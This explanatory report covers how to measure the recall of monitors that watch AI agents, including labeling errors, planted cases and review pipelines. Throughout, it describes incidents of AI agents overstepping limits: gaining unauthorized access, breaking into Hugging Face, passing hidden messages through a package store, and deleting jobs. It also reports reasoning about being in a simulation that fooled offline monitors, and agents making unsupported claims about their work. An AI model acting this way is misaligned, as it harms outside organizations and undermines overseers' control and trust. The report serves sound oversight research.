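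Anthropic has tested different monitors on the same four incidents, in which Claude models taking cybersecurity tests gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. In the incident that Anthropic considers most worrying, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository while repeatedly writing in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. Anthropic's new offline monitors, which read agents' reasoning after the event, caught the other incidents but would have missed this one because they classified the environment as simulated based on that reasoning. Anthropic's new live monitors, which can block an action, reliably caught the behavior.

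The same reasoning might also have misled a second offline monitor that read it, and the incident would then have been on neither list. An agent's explanation of its actions won't mislead a tool that watches network traffic, though such a tool has weaknesses too. A cybersecurity tool at OpenAI detected unusual account activity, and its alert on July 19 led to the discovery that OpenAI's agents had a role in the Hugging Face break-in.

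If the lists are still dependent, statisticians can use a weaker assumption. *Doubly robust capture-recapture methods for estimating population size* (2021) assumes only that two of the lists are independent among cases with the same recorded characteristics. A company might group sessions by length and by the tools the agent used, then apply the formula to each group.

In the example with easy and hard sessions, this gives the right answer for the easy group, 380 × 100 / 95 = 400. For the hard group, it gives 20 × 0 / 0, which is undefined. *drpop* (2021) explains that the lists must overlap but must not be identical. If people had reported 30 hard sessions and one was also on the monitor's list, the estimate would be 20 × 30 / 1 = 600. If two were on both lists, it would be 300. The company also has to know which sessions are hard, and its records may contain nothing that distinguishes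 them.

A third detector gives analysts seven counts, one for each combination of detectors that caught a case. They can use these counts to fit a log-linear model, which allows any two detectors to favor the same cases but assumes that the link between those two is equally strong whether or not the third detector caught the case. *Population Size Estimation with Many Lists and Heterogeneity* (2024) notes that this kind of assumption is harder to interpret with more than three lists (here, detectors), and that the total number of cases can't be identified at all if the lists are "irreparably dependent". A type of harm that none of the detectors can recognize doesn't appear in any of the counts.

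### Dating the known cases

Publicity can also make known cases unlike missed ones. Drug-safety researchers search reports from doctors, patients and manufacturers for unrecognized side effects. They used to test their search methods mainly on well-known ones. But once a side effect becomes public, doctors may report it more often or prescribe the drug differently, which changes the data. A method can then score well because the publicity has made the side effect easier to find.

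In *A time-indexed reference standard of adverse drug reactions*, Harpaz, Odgers and colleagues (2014) built a test set to avoid this. They started with 975 safety-related changes that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) made to drug labels in 2013. They then applied ten filtering rules, partly to ensure that each side effect was new that year, which left 91 changes. After merging closely related side effects and different brands of the same drug, they had 62 drug–side effect pairs, each with the month of the label change. They also made 75 negative controls by randomly pairing drugs and side effects from the same set and checking that the drug's label didn't mention the side effect.

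A researcher can run a search method on only the data from before each label change and see which of the 62 pairs it flags. The researcher can also use the dates to work out how many months before the FDA's announcement the method would have flagged them.

The owner of a risk monitor could likewise record both when each incident happened and when anyone first learned of that kind of behavior. Suppose that in March, agents start saving customer records in a shared calendar. An employee notices in June, the company warns all its staff, and they report 60 such sessions in July. A monitor that catches 55 of the 60 has done well on sessions that staff had just learned to recognize. Similar sessions from March to May, found later in the logs, would better test whether the monitor can detect something new. The tester should still use a version of the monitor frozen before June, as in any back-test.

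Dates solve only part of the problem, because somebody still had to discover each of the 62 side effects. Harpaz and colleagues warn against testing methods on the same data source used to build the test set. They also mention that the FDA bases its decisions partly on reports from doctors and patients. The test set may therefore favor methods that search those reports, and it leaves out any side effect that has never been added to a label.

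### Reading old logs again

Companies can also look for missed cases directly by running a newer monitor over stored logs. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI reviewed the reasoning, actions and final outputs in millions of rollouts from earlier training and evaluation runs. It found that agents increasingly probed infrastructure outside their tasks during part of one training run that contributed to the model mainly responsible for the incident. In one such run, the overall rate of unauthorized communication between agents stayed fairly constant, but more serious forms, such as sharing data they weren't meant to share, rose sharply.

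OpenAI says it improved the review's recall for the types of behavior seen in the incident "with the benefit of hindsight". It gives no figure for that recall. Hindsight is useful here because the purpose is to find more cases of a known kind, but it doesn't help the review find unfamiliar kinds of harm that may be in the same logs.

OpenAI's disclosure in July prompted Anthropic to do a similar review. Anthropic looked at 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude might have had internet access and found three incidents. The AI agent it had used to search for relevant runs missed some. Anthropic noticed this in August while gathering transcripts for METR, and the missing runs contained a fourth incident, from January.

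Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. It first filtered them for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and sent the resulting 9.2 million (1.9%) to Claude for review. Claude found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

This makes it less likely that Anthropic overlooked many more such incidents, but the perfect score is based on only four cases. A search with a recall of 40% would still find all four about 2.6% of the time. Anthropic also knew what the four looked like when it widened the search. The first pass looked for internet access, so it would have been a poor way to find harm entirely inside the company's own systems.

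Re-reading old logs can show that a monitor's recall is lower than people thought, but not that it is high. Suppose a monitor caught 400 risky sessions in January, and a newer monitor finds 60 more in the same logs, all confirmed by reviewers. The old monitor's recall was at most 400 / 460, or 87%. It was lower than that if both monitors missed other risky sessions.

The newly found cases can also show whether missed cases resemble the ones testers had in mind. At Anthropic they did not, since its tests before release had never included a cybersecurity exercise that both gave mixed signals about whether the environment was real and had no solution within the permitted scope. Four incidents, all in exercises built by the same outside partner, are too few to show everything the tests left out, but they are better evidence on this question than any number of cases the testers invented.

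### Making planted cases more realistic

GovAI recommends that planted attacks resemble the real attacks they stand for, because otherwise the results are not informative. Each run in Anthropic's incidents lasted between about 10 and 34 hours of active work, so a planted session that lasts a few minutes and contains one plainly forbidden act is much easier to catch. Realistic planted cases would be as long as real sessions and involve the same kinds of work. They would also contain reasoning written by an agent during the task, because such reasoning misled Anthropic's offline monitors.

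Testers can get closer to this by starting from the record of a real incident. To study why its models misbehaved, Anthropic restarted them from chosen points in the incident transcripts after editing the evidence they saw. A tester could use the same technique to produce several versions of an incident and see which ones the monitor flags. Anthropic has published the Mythos 5 transcript so that others can build on it, but the transcript will become a weaker test once newer models have trained on it.

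Agents may also behave differently in a staged incident than in a real one. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 scenario, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took a severely harmful action roughly 30% of the time, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5. But the two newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the results to real environments. A company that uses such runs as planted cases should be cautious too, because a monitor may react to the agent's remarks about a simulation as well as to the harmful act.

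A company can check whether its planted cases are realistic by mixing them with records of real incidents and asking reviewers to identify which are which. If the reviewers are right much more often than chance, the planted cases differ from the real ones in some way that reviewers can detect.

It can also compare the monitor's score on planted cases with its score on the next real incidents found by other means. Suppose the monitor catches 90% of planted cases but only four of the next ten real incidents. A monitor that caught 90% of real incidents would do that badly less than once in 5,000 tries. The planted cases were too easy, and the best starting point for new ones is the six incidents the monitor missed.

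## Who decides whether a case was really missed?

To say that a monitor missed six out of ten incidents, someone first has to decide that all ten were risky. That decision is called the reference label, and it can be wrong. If a labeler marks a harmless unflagged session as risky, the company counts a miss that never happened, and if the labeler overlooks a risky one, a real miss goes uncounted. Planted cases mostly avoid this problem because the tester already knows which ones are risky, but nobody knows that in advance for a random sample of unflagged sessions.

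Both people and language models make these errors. The dispute is over which should supply the labels, and whether a company can correct for the errors afterwards.

### The case for each kind of labeler

Models can label far more cases than people can. Pinterest's system labels more than a million items a day, which Dobi and colleagues say is about 100 times the human rate. Models also spare people from looking at disturbing material, and they can label an employee's session without any colleague reading it.

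Models are fairly consistent too. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran eight model judge designs three times each on the same medical notes, and the judges gave a note the same verdict across runs 93.2% of the time. But the judges were close to chance at noticing missing information, so they could make the same mistake in every run.

Experts know things that aren't in the record. A security engineer may know that an odd-looking file transfer is a scheduled backup, or that a routine-looking one went to a supplier the company dropped last month. An expert can also be asked to defend a label, and an employer or a court can hold them responsible for it. A model can't be held responsible, although the company that chose it can be held responsible for that choice.

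On ordinary content, the gap in quality between model and human labels can be small. Dobi and colleagues calculated F1 scores for both, treating policy specialists' labels as correct. A majority vote of three models came within 1.8 points of a single trained reviewer in one policy area and 0.6 points in another. In the first area, individual models' recall ranged from 14 points below the reviewer's to four points above, so a company that switches labeling models may get different results even if the content has not changed.

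### When labeling errors outnumber the misses

As in the earlier example, suppose one unflagged session in 10,000 is risky and a labeling model wrongly marks 0.1% of harmless sessions as risky (a specificity of 99.9%). If its sensitivity is 90%, it reports about 11 misses per 10,000 unflagged sessions, when the true number is one.

Applying these labels to all 998,000 unflagged sessions in the million-session month would give about 1,088 misses instead of the true 100. The monitor's recall would appear to be 27% instead of 80%, so a good monitor would look like the bad one in the earlier table.

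Nearly all of this error comes from the harmless sessions. Even if the model's sensitivity were only 50%, it would still report about 10.5 misses in 10,000. Dobi and colleagues reach the same conclusion for rare violations and write their labeling prompts to minimize false alarms while keeping recall acceptable.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.01% of messages, or one in 10,000, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI warns that when events are this rare, small differences in measurement can change the reported numbers significantly.

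### The Rogan-Gladen correction

If a company knows how often its labeler is wrong, it can work backwards to the true rate. Let p be the true share of risky sessions, q the share that the labeler marks as risky, Se its sensitivity and Sp its specificity. The marked sessions are the risky ones it caught plus the harmless ones it got wrong:

q = p × Se + (1 − p) × (1 − Sp)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) solves this equation for p, which gives the estimator that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

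p = (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

In the example, q is 0.00109, so p = (0.00109 + 0.999 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.999 − 1), or about 0.0001. The correction recovers the true rate of one in 10,000.

This works only because the example uses the exact specificity. The table shows what happens if the true specificity is 99.90% but the company's estimate is slightly off.

| Estimated specificity | Corrected misses per 10,000 | Estimated recall |
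|---|---|---|
| 99.95% | 6.6 | 38% |
| 99.92% | 3.2 | 55% |
| 99.90% (correct) | 1.0 | 80% |
| 99.89% | below zero | 100%, if the company treats a negative number as zero |

An error of a few hundredths of a percentage point in the model's specificity is enough to change whether the monitor looks excellent or poor. To estimate that specificity to within 0.01 percentage points, experts would have to check about 384,000 harmless sessions, far more than the 30,000 that were already too expensive to read every month. If they checked 10,000 and found that the model had wrongly marked ten, the 95% interval for its specificity would run from about 99.82% to 99.95%. The monitor's recall could then be anywhere from 37% to 100%.

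*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses the correction where the labeled category is more common. A model judged whether pairs of comments by different reviewers of a scientific paper were similar. On pairs with known answers, it correctly labeled 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones (a specificity of 96.8%). The researchers set the corrected rate to zero whenever the model labeled fewer than 3.2% of pairs as similar. This rule is sensible, but if a company used the same labeler to look for misses that occur once in 10,000 cases, the corrected rate would be either zero or noise.

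The correction also fails when the labeler never marks a case, because q is then zero and the formula gives zero or a negative number, whatever the true rate is. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied their company's agent for taking food and drink orders. The automated quality gate reported no failures in 100 test conversations, while a human analyst confirmed 23 defects.

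The labeling model had flagged many of the problems. In a larger set of 220 conversations, it wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125. But its scoring form covered only the customer's intent, the brand's tone of voice and personalization. Of 114 notes about order confirmations or cart contents, 113 went under tone of voice, and the gate didn't use those scores. The company could probably have gained more from adding a category and connecting the scores to the gate than from a better model. The evidence comes from one agent in conversations designed to be difficult, so the figures may not apply elsewhere. Still, a company should check that its labels include a category for the harm it wants to catch.

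### Error rates that change with the agent

The denominator in the correction, Se + Sp − 1, is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect labeler and 0 for one that guesses. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, explains that the variance of the corrected estimate grows with 1/J², so halving J makes the variance about four times as large. He recommends reporting J with any corrected result. This is good advice, but when misses are rare, a company also has to compare the labeler's false alarm rate with the miss rate, even if J is as high as the 0.90 in the example above.

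More worryingly, Fiedler found that J can depend on which model's answers are being labeled. He used Mistral Large to mark two other models' answers to biology questions. Its J was 0.38 for one model's answers and only 0.09 for the other's. When he compared the two models using Mistral Large's error rates on just one of them, the estimated difference could be in the wrong direction with high apparent confidence.

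A company that measured its labeler's errors in March therefore can't assume that those measurements still apply in September if its agents now run on a different model. It might conclude that the monitor's recall had fallen when recall had in fact risen. It needs new expert labels each time the agents' model changes, even if the labeler stays the same.

### Combining many model labels with a few expert ones

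Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, doesn't need separate estimates of sensitivity and specificity. A model labels a large number of cases, experts label a small random sample, and the difference between them on that sample corrects the model's total. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives the general formula. For a miss rate, it comes to:

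Estimated miss rate = λ × G + (E − λ × g)

Here G is the share of the large set that the model labels as misses. E is the share of the small sample that the experts label as misses, and g is the share of that sample that the model labels as misses. The weight λ sets how much the model's labels count, and when λ is zero, the estimate uses only the experts' labels.

Suppose a hospital wants to know what share of the patients its monitor cleared were at risk. A model labels 100,000 of these patients and marks 6% as misses. Experts read the records of 1,000 others, chosen at random, and mark 5% as misses. The model marks 6.5% of the same 1,000. With λ set to 1, the estimate is 6% + (5% − 6.5%), or 4.5%.

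If the model wrongly marked 20 of the 1,000 and overlooked five, this estimate is about as precise as one from 1,900 expert labels. With λ at about 0.7, it is as precise as one from 2,500, more than twice as many as the hospital's experts made.

The method mainly requires that the experts' sample be drawn at random from the same population as the large set. If it is, the estimate is right on average for any fixed λ, even when the model's labels are biased. If the experts instead read cases that somebody found interesting, the correction may be wrong by any amount. The method also treats the experts' labels as correct, so it can't fix their mistakes.

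It helps much less when misses are rare. If experts read 10,000 unflagged sessions in the million-session month, they will find one miss on average, and the model will wrongly mark about ten sessions. With λ at 1, chance variation in those ten would make the confidence interval about three times as wide as it would be with the expert labels alone. The best value of λ is about 0.08, which saves only about 7% of the reading. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) also warns that inaccurate predictions can make the results worse. According to *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), uninformative predictions leave the required number of expert labels unchanged.

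When misses are rare, it is better to have experts check every session the model marks. The model would mark about 1,088 of the 998,000 unflagged sessions, which experts could read in about 91 hours at five minutes each. They would confirm about 90 real misses and discard the false alarms, so no formula is needed to correct for them. The company would then estimate recall at 400 / 490, or 82%, close to the true 80%.

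However, that estimate includes only misses that the model detected. If the model's sensitivity were 40% instead of 90%, experts would confirm only 40 misses and the monitor's recall would appear higher, at 91%. The company still needs a random sample of the sessions that both the monitor and the model cleared.

### Why model judges overlook missing information

Fox and colleagues give a reason to expect low sensitivity for some kinds of miss. They studied AI "scribes" that draft clinical notes from medical consultations. In published audits, the most common error was omission, where the note leaves out something that came up in the consultation. A second model, the judge, usually checks the note against the transcript. The researchers, who run such a judge commercially, wanted to know whether it detects omissions.

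To get notes with a known fact missing, they first listed the facts in each transcript, repaired the reference note so that it contained them, and then made a copy with one error. This produced 500 pairs of notes, 298 with a fact removed and 202 with something added or altered. Removing a fact was hard because a note can state the same fact more than once. Of 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact, only 71 passed the checks.

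The eight judge designs covered every combination of three choices: whether to ask about missing information as well as accuracy, whether to request a yes/no verdict or a score, and whether to ask once or eight times. The researchers measured how often a judge rated the flawed note below the correct version, counting ties as half, so guessing would score 50%.

| | Added or altered content | Omissions |
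|---|---|---|
| Flawed note rated lower, across the eight designs | 79% to 94% | 50% to 63% |

None of the eight designs was usable when a judge saw one note without its paired version, as it would in practice. The best-scoring design flagged 8.3% of notes with an omission and 6.5% of correct notes. Giving a judge more room to reason raised its result for omissions on the paired test from 57% to 67%, but its results for added and altered content also rose, so the gap between omissions and other errors remained. Two of the designs showed the same gap on a model from a different developer.

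The researchers suggest that omissions are harder for the judge to catch than invented statements because they leave no text to check against the transcript. In the solution that worked best, one model lists the facts in the transcript without seeing the note, another step grades how serious each fact is, and a model then checks whether each fact appears in the note. The method flags the note if any critical fact is absent. This caught 24.6% of notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 2.7% of correct ones. A single long prompt that followed a similar procedure caught 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%. Neither caught many omissions when the same fact still appeared elsewhere in the note.

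The researchers then tried the rule on 261 notes from commercial scribes. It flagged 45 of the 87 notes with a verified omission, and in 34 of those 45 it identified the same missing fact as the earlier verification. But it also flagged 22.4% of the 174 notes in which verification had found no omission. Some of those flags may be correct, because the verification could have missed omissions too. Even so, the thresholds set on constructed notes did not carry over to real ones.

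The risky part of an agent's session is also often an omission. An agent might delete a database without asking for approval, or send a file without checking who will receive it. A labeler asked "Did anything go wrong?" has to notice the missing step. It would probably do better with a list of required steps and a separate question about each, such as "Did the agent get approval before deleting the data?" This is only an inference from medical notes, and the list can't include a requirement nobody has thought of.

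### A model judge that believed the agent

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found a different bias in the model they used to decide whether the execution log supported coding agents' claims. As a check, they had a person rejudge 99 of the claims without seeing the model's verdicts.

| | Model found support | Model found no support |
|---|---|---|
| Person found support | 29 | 7 |
| Person found no support | 37 | 26 |

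The model accepted 37 of the 63 claims that the person found unsupported, and rejected only seven of the 36 that the person accepted. The two agreed on 56% of claims. Their kappa was 0.185, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

To their credit, the researchers published the failed check and drew no conclusions from the model's overall finding that 35.3% of claims lacked support. They treat the figure as a lower bound because the model's errors favoured the agents. Without the check, it might have become a widely quoted estimate.

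The check used one model, one set of instructions and one human coder, so it doesn't show that every model judge accepts claims this readily. Yang and colleagues' detector, which ran on a newer model with detailed instructions, caught 87% of unfaithful claims. A company can't tell how reliable its judge is until people label some of the same cases without seeing the judge's answers.

### How often human reviewers agree

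Experts disagree with each other too. OpenAI asked psychiatrists and psychologists to rate more than 1,800 model responses in serious mental health situations. The clinicians agreed on whether a response was desirable in 71% to 77% of cases. Two clinicians who each approved half of the responses at random would agree 50% of the time, so the actual agreement is well above chance but too low to treat clinicians' judgments as a fixed standard.

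Agreement can also look better than it is when risky cases are rare. If two reviewers each mark one session in 10,000 as risky but never the same one, they agree on 99.98% of sessions without agreeing on any risky one. Companies should report how many cases both reviewers marked and how many only one marked.

In Zhang and colleagues' study, two annotators separately read transcripts of 80 conversations with the ordering agent, without seeing the automated judge's scores. They agreed on 72 of the 80, or 90%, with a kappa of 0.61. One marked 15 conversations as defective and the other marked nine, with eight in common. In seven of the eight disagreements, one annotator had found a genuine defect that the other had overlooked. The annotator who marked nine must have missed at least six real defects, so even a careful reader working alone can miss a large share of them.

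Other disagreements are about what should count. In the audit that supplied Fox and colleagues' commercial notes, changing the standard raised the share of notes with something to report from 27.8% to 96.5%. A physician also rechecked ten facts that the judging system had graded as critical. The physician agreed with that grade for only one fact when grading blind, and for six after seeing more context. The physician considered all ten clinically important, so the disagreement was only about the grade.

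Written definitions help graders agree. Two models that graded the severity of facts without a rubric had a kappa of 0.18. Two graders with a written rubric reached 0.66, but the graders and some of the facts were different, so the rubric may not explain the whole improvement. A company should publish its definition of a risky case next to its recall figure and show how much the disputed cases change that figure. For example, suppose reviewers find four misses in a sample of 10,000 unflagged sessions but disagree about one of them. Recall is about 50% if the disputed case counts as a miss and about 57% if it doesn't.

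### Keeping reviewers alert

Reviewers may also stop reading carefully when the monitor is usually right. If one unflagged session in 10,000 is a miss and each session takes five minutes to review, a reviewer will work full-time for about five months, on average, before finding a miss. Their attention will probably fade over the course of an afternoon.

There is little direct evidence on how well people review thousands of sessions that a monitor has already cleared. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich cite a study of four software engineers who became less engaged as a task with a coding assistant went on and overlooked details of the assistant's work. They also cite interviews with 17 developers who relied on spot checks more than full reviews, and experiments in which a better interface for finding errors increased people's confidence more than their accuracy. These people were supervising agents,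 which is more varied work than reviewing cleared sessions.

Blind double review is the usual safeguard. Two reviewers read the same session without seeing the monitor's score, a model's label or each other's verdict, and a third person settles disagreements. This catches many individual mistakes. Dobi and colleagues found that a majority vote of three human reviewers scored higher on F1 than a single reviewer, by 3.4 points in one policy area and 2.7 in the other. Pinterest tests its labeling models against such votes before relying on the models.

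Reading all 30,000 sessions twice would take 5,000 hours. A company could have a second person read only 3,000 of them, but if one session in 10,000 contains a miss, those 3,000 would probably contain none, and the company couldn't tell how many misses the first reviewer overlooks.

Mixing in known risky sessions works better. Suppose a company adds 40 of them to the 10,000 sessions its reviewers read, and the reviewers catch 30, so their sensitivity is about 75%. If they also found four real misses, from which the company estimated 399 misses in total, the corrected estimate is 399 / 0.75, or 532, and the monitor's estimated recall falls from 50% to 43%. As with other planted cases, the added sessions have to be about as hard to spot as real ones.

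## When does a flag count as a catch, and who should verify it?

In the recall figures so far, a risky session counts as caught once the monitor flags it. But a flag prevents harm only if someone reads it, recognizes the risk and acts in time. On June 27, 2026, a security tool at OpenAI flagged unusual activity by AI agents taking a cybersecurity test. Staff investigated and let the test continue, and two weeks later OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The June flag would still count as a catch, even though nobody stopped the agents.

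The people who build a monitor have a fair reason to count a flag as a catch, because they don't control what happens after it. The people the monitor is supposed to protect care only about whether someone stopped the harm. A company therefore needs to count both flags and harms stopped, and it has to decide who should do the counting. Its own staff can see everything but have an interest in a good result, while outsiders are more independent but depend on the company for access.

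### From a flag to a stopped incident

A company's handling of a risky session can fail at five points. The monitor may not examine the session, or may examine it and not flag it. A later filter meant to cut false alarms may discard the flag. A reviewer may read the session and judge it harmless. Or the company may act too late. The table follows 1,000 risky sessions through an imaginary company.

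| Stage | Share that passes | Risky sessions left |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor examines the session | 90% | 900 |
| The monitor flags it | 80% | 720 |
| The filter keeps the flag | 87.5% | 630 |
| A reviewer judges it risky | 80% | 504 |
| The company acts in time | 90% | about 454 |

The filter and the reviewers together keep 70% of the risky sessions that the monitor flags, so the company stops about 45% of all risky sessions (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9). The monitor's builders can still truthfully report that it flags 80% of the risky sessions it examines.

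Improving the monitor alone would raise the overall rate less than fixing the filter and the human review. If the monitor flagged every risky session it examined, the overall rate would rise to 57%. The rate would rise to 65% with the current monitor if the filter and the reviewers never dropped a risky session.

Reviewers' time can also limit the overall rate, especially when risky sessions increase. Suppose reviewers can read 50 sessions a week, and the monitor flags 500, of which 40 are risky. The filter passes on 50, including 35 of the risky ones. If a faulty update to the agents raises the number of risky flagged sessions to 120 one week, the reviewers can still read only 50, so the share of risky flagged sessions that reach them falls from 87.5% to at most 42%.

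### Why each rate must depend on the stage before

Multiplying the stages' rates works only if the company measures each rate on the risky sessions that passed the previous stage. If it measures every stage on all risky sessions, the result can be too high or too low. For example, if a monitor flags 80% of all risky sessions and reviewers recognize 70% of them, anywhere from 50% to 70% could pass both stages, depending on how often the monitor and the reviewers miss the same sessions.

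Suppose 500 risky sessions are blatant and 500 are subtle. The monitor flags all the blatant ones and 300 of the subtle ones, or 80% overall. Reviewers recognize 90% of blatant sessions and 50% of subtle ones, so they would recognize 70% in a test on all 1,000. But they see only the 800 flagged sessions, and they recognize 600 of those, or 75%, because flagged sessions are blatant more often than average. The share of risky sessions that are both flagged and recognized is therefore 60%, higher than the 56% obtained by multiplying 80% by 70%.

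A filter between the two stages could have the opposite effect. If it mistakes 400 blatant sessions for staff testing the system and discards them, the reviewers receive 100 blatant sessions and 300 subtle ones. They recognize 240 of the 400 they receive, so their rate falls to 60%, although they are just as skilled as before.

Coverage should likewise be measured as the share of risky sessions that the monitor examines, not the share of traffic. Suppose a company monitors all its coding sessions, which make up 95% of its traffic, and almost none of its research sessions. It can truthfully report 95% coverage, but if 40% of the risky sessions are in research, the monitor examines only about 60% of the risky sessions.

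It also matters whether a company counts sessions or requests as examined. If a monitor reads a random 1% of an agent's requests, it has a 95% chance of reading at least one request from a session of 300. But if only three of those requests contain the harmful act, it has a 3% chance of reading any of the three. A company that counts this session as examined should expect the next rate, the share of examined sessions that the monitor flags, to be very low.

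A company can avoid most of these problems by planting cases at the start and counting how many get through every stage. If 45 of 100 planted cases end in timely action, the overall rate is 45%, with an interval from 35% to 55%. The company can also see at which stage each of the other 55 was lost.

### When is action in time?

Whether a flag comes in time depends on the harm. OpenAI's agents went from running code on a single Hugging Face machine to having administrator access across several clusters of machines in under 13 hours. A reviewer who read a flag the next morning would have been too late to prevent most of the break-in, but could still have limited what followed.

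An offline monitor reads the record after the AI has acted, so it can't prevent a single irreversible act, such as publishing a secret. It can still help against sabotage that builds up over weeks. Companies should therefore set a time limit for catching each kind of harm before they score the monitor, because once they have the results, it is tempting to accept whatever delay the monitor had.

The clock should also start at the first harmful act, not when the company hears about it. In April 2026, Anthropic learned from an outside tip that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain a key to its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it. By then the access had been open for several weeks, and for roughly two of those weeks it had included Claude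 Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models.

### How much of its own traffic Anthropic monitors

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has an appendix on how the company monitors its internal use of AI, with sections on evaluations of the monitors and on their limitations. The blog post ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) lists the coverage for different kinds of traffic. ("Extended thinking" means that the model reasons at length before it answers.)

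| Internal traffic | Share the offline monitors read |
|---|---|
| Extended-thinking responses from common agent software | All |
| Extended-thinking responses that involve tools | 5% |
| Impactful tool calls from common coding agents | 25% |
| Other traffic that involves tools | 0.2% |
| Everything else | 0.02%, not consistently |

A second stage then filters out false alarms and passes about 50 agent runs a week to researchers for manual review. The sampling rates are useful to publish, but they aren't the first factor in the multiplication, because they describe traffic, not risky sessions. Sampling less of the traffic that seems less dangerous makes sense if the company judges the danger correctly. But according to ai.rud.is, the cybersecurity incidents that led Anthropic to raise its estimate of misalignment risk all happened in the category sampled at 0.2%.

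Some agents weren't monitored at all. In one incident, an employee whose AI use Anthropic wasn't logging gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Outdated instructions led the agent to start sub-agents with fewer restrictions than they should have had, and one deleted a large number of jobs. Staff found out because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but can't confirm this because it has no monitoring record.

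Anthropic says it now has blocking controls that would very likely have prevented the sub-agents from running this way. In a later post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company adds that it has expanded offline monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier models as agents. The August percentages may therefore already be out of date. Any coverage figure needs a date and a list of what the company has left out.

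### Eleven months without a classifier

The August report also disclosed a much longer gap. Anthropic uses classifiers to block responses that could help someone build a biological weapon. From May 2025, when it first released models with these safeguards, until April 2026, the classifiers didn't run on any traffic through the platforms where contractors talk to Claude and rate its responses. Roughly 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but many of the vendors' checks could not have stopped even a fairly unsophisticated attacker.

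The cause was a software setting, meant only for internal use, that turned off both the blocking and the logging of anything the classifiers would have flagged. The classifiers may have had excellent recall in tests, but their coverage on the contractor platforms was zero, so their overall rate there was also zero.

Because the logging was off, the platforms' records contained no flags, just as they would if nobody had misused the models. Staff could still have noticed the problem, because some contractors were trying to provoke harmful responses as part of their work ("red-teaming"). When Anthropic later scanned the old conversations, it found 1,197 that looked high-risk, or between three and four a day. The original classifiers might have flagged more or fewer, but a week without any flags would have been a strong sign of a fault. A planted case each day, like those that OpenAI's automated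 probers now send, would have revealed the gap almost immediately.

Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 5 to scan everything people wrote on the platforms during the period. The table shows where the 1,197 flagged transcripts came from and how many of them staff read.

| Source | Flagged transcripts | Read by staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams | 757 | not given |
| Deliberate red-teaming | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
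| Everyone else | 62 | 62 |

Staff read 92 transcripts and found no clearly concerning misuse, although a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. This is plausible because, according to ai.rud.is, Anthropic believes meaningful help with a biological weapon would take repeated conversations over weeks.

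The red-teaming transcripts are weaker evidence. Finding no misuse in a sample of 30 is consistent with misuse in up to about 10% of the 378 transcripts. Being a red-teamer also doesn't prove innocence. The Next Web reports that Anthropic thinks a malicious person could probably have been hired for such work before April 2026.

The result also depends on Sonnet 5's recall. Anthropic could estimate that recall from the red-teaming conversations if people picked them without looking at Sonnet 5's flags. However, a contractor hiding their purpose might be harder to detect.

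The scan was possible only because Anthropic had kept the transcripts. For the deleted jobs, it had no record to go back to. Companies that promise not to store customers' conversations face the same problem. ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic is moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days, because some attacks become visible only across many requests. Thirty days would still be far too short to re-check an 11-month gap.

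Anthropic's first risk report, published in February 2026 while the gap was still open, did not treat the contractor platforms as a source of risk. The company has now changed its February rating for this risk from very low to low. Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* (2026) gives the new rating as low but not negligible. Anthropic also says the discovery makes it more likely that it has other, similar problems it doesn't know about, which seems right because the setting that caused this gap also hid it.

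### OpenAI's warnings before the Hugging Face break-in

People and tools at OpenAI detected the agents' behavior several times, but the difficulty came afterward. The table is based on OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | Who noticed, and what they did |
|---|---|---|
| About May 26 | Left each other messages in a store of software packages and reached the internet | An internal team saw both |
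| June 27 | Scanned the research network | A security tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity test and advised that stopping it wasn't necessary |
| July 4 to 5 | Used the package store so heavily that it failed | Monitoring systems raised an alert. Responders found that agents had gained administrator control of the store and took it offline |
| July 7 | None recorded | OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests |
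| July 11 to 13 | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16 |
| July 19 | Took over parts of OpenAI's own research systems | A security tool raised an alert |
| July 20 | None recorded | OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in and began shutting down the test |

When OpenAI caught the behavior depends on what counts as a catch. Someone in the company saw it 46 days before the break-in began. A tool raised an alert 14 days before, and responders took technical action six days before, though the tests restarted two days later. The company did not recognize that its agents were attacking another organization until nine days after the break-in began.

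By June 27, the monitor had examined the right activity, the tool had flagged it, and the responders had worked out that agents were using the package store as a message board and as a way into the network. Yet OpenAI says that when it responded to the July alert, neither the message board nor its significance was apparent to the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents.

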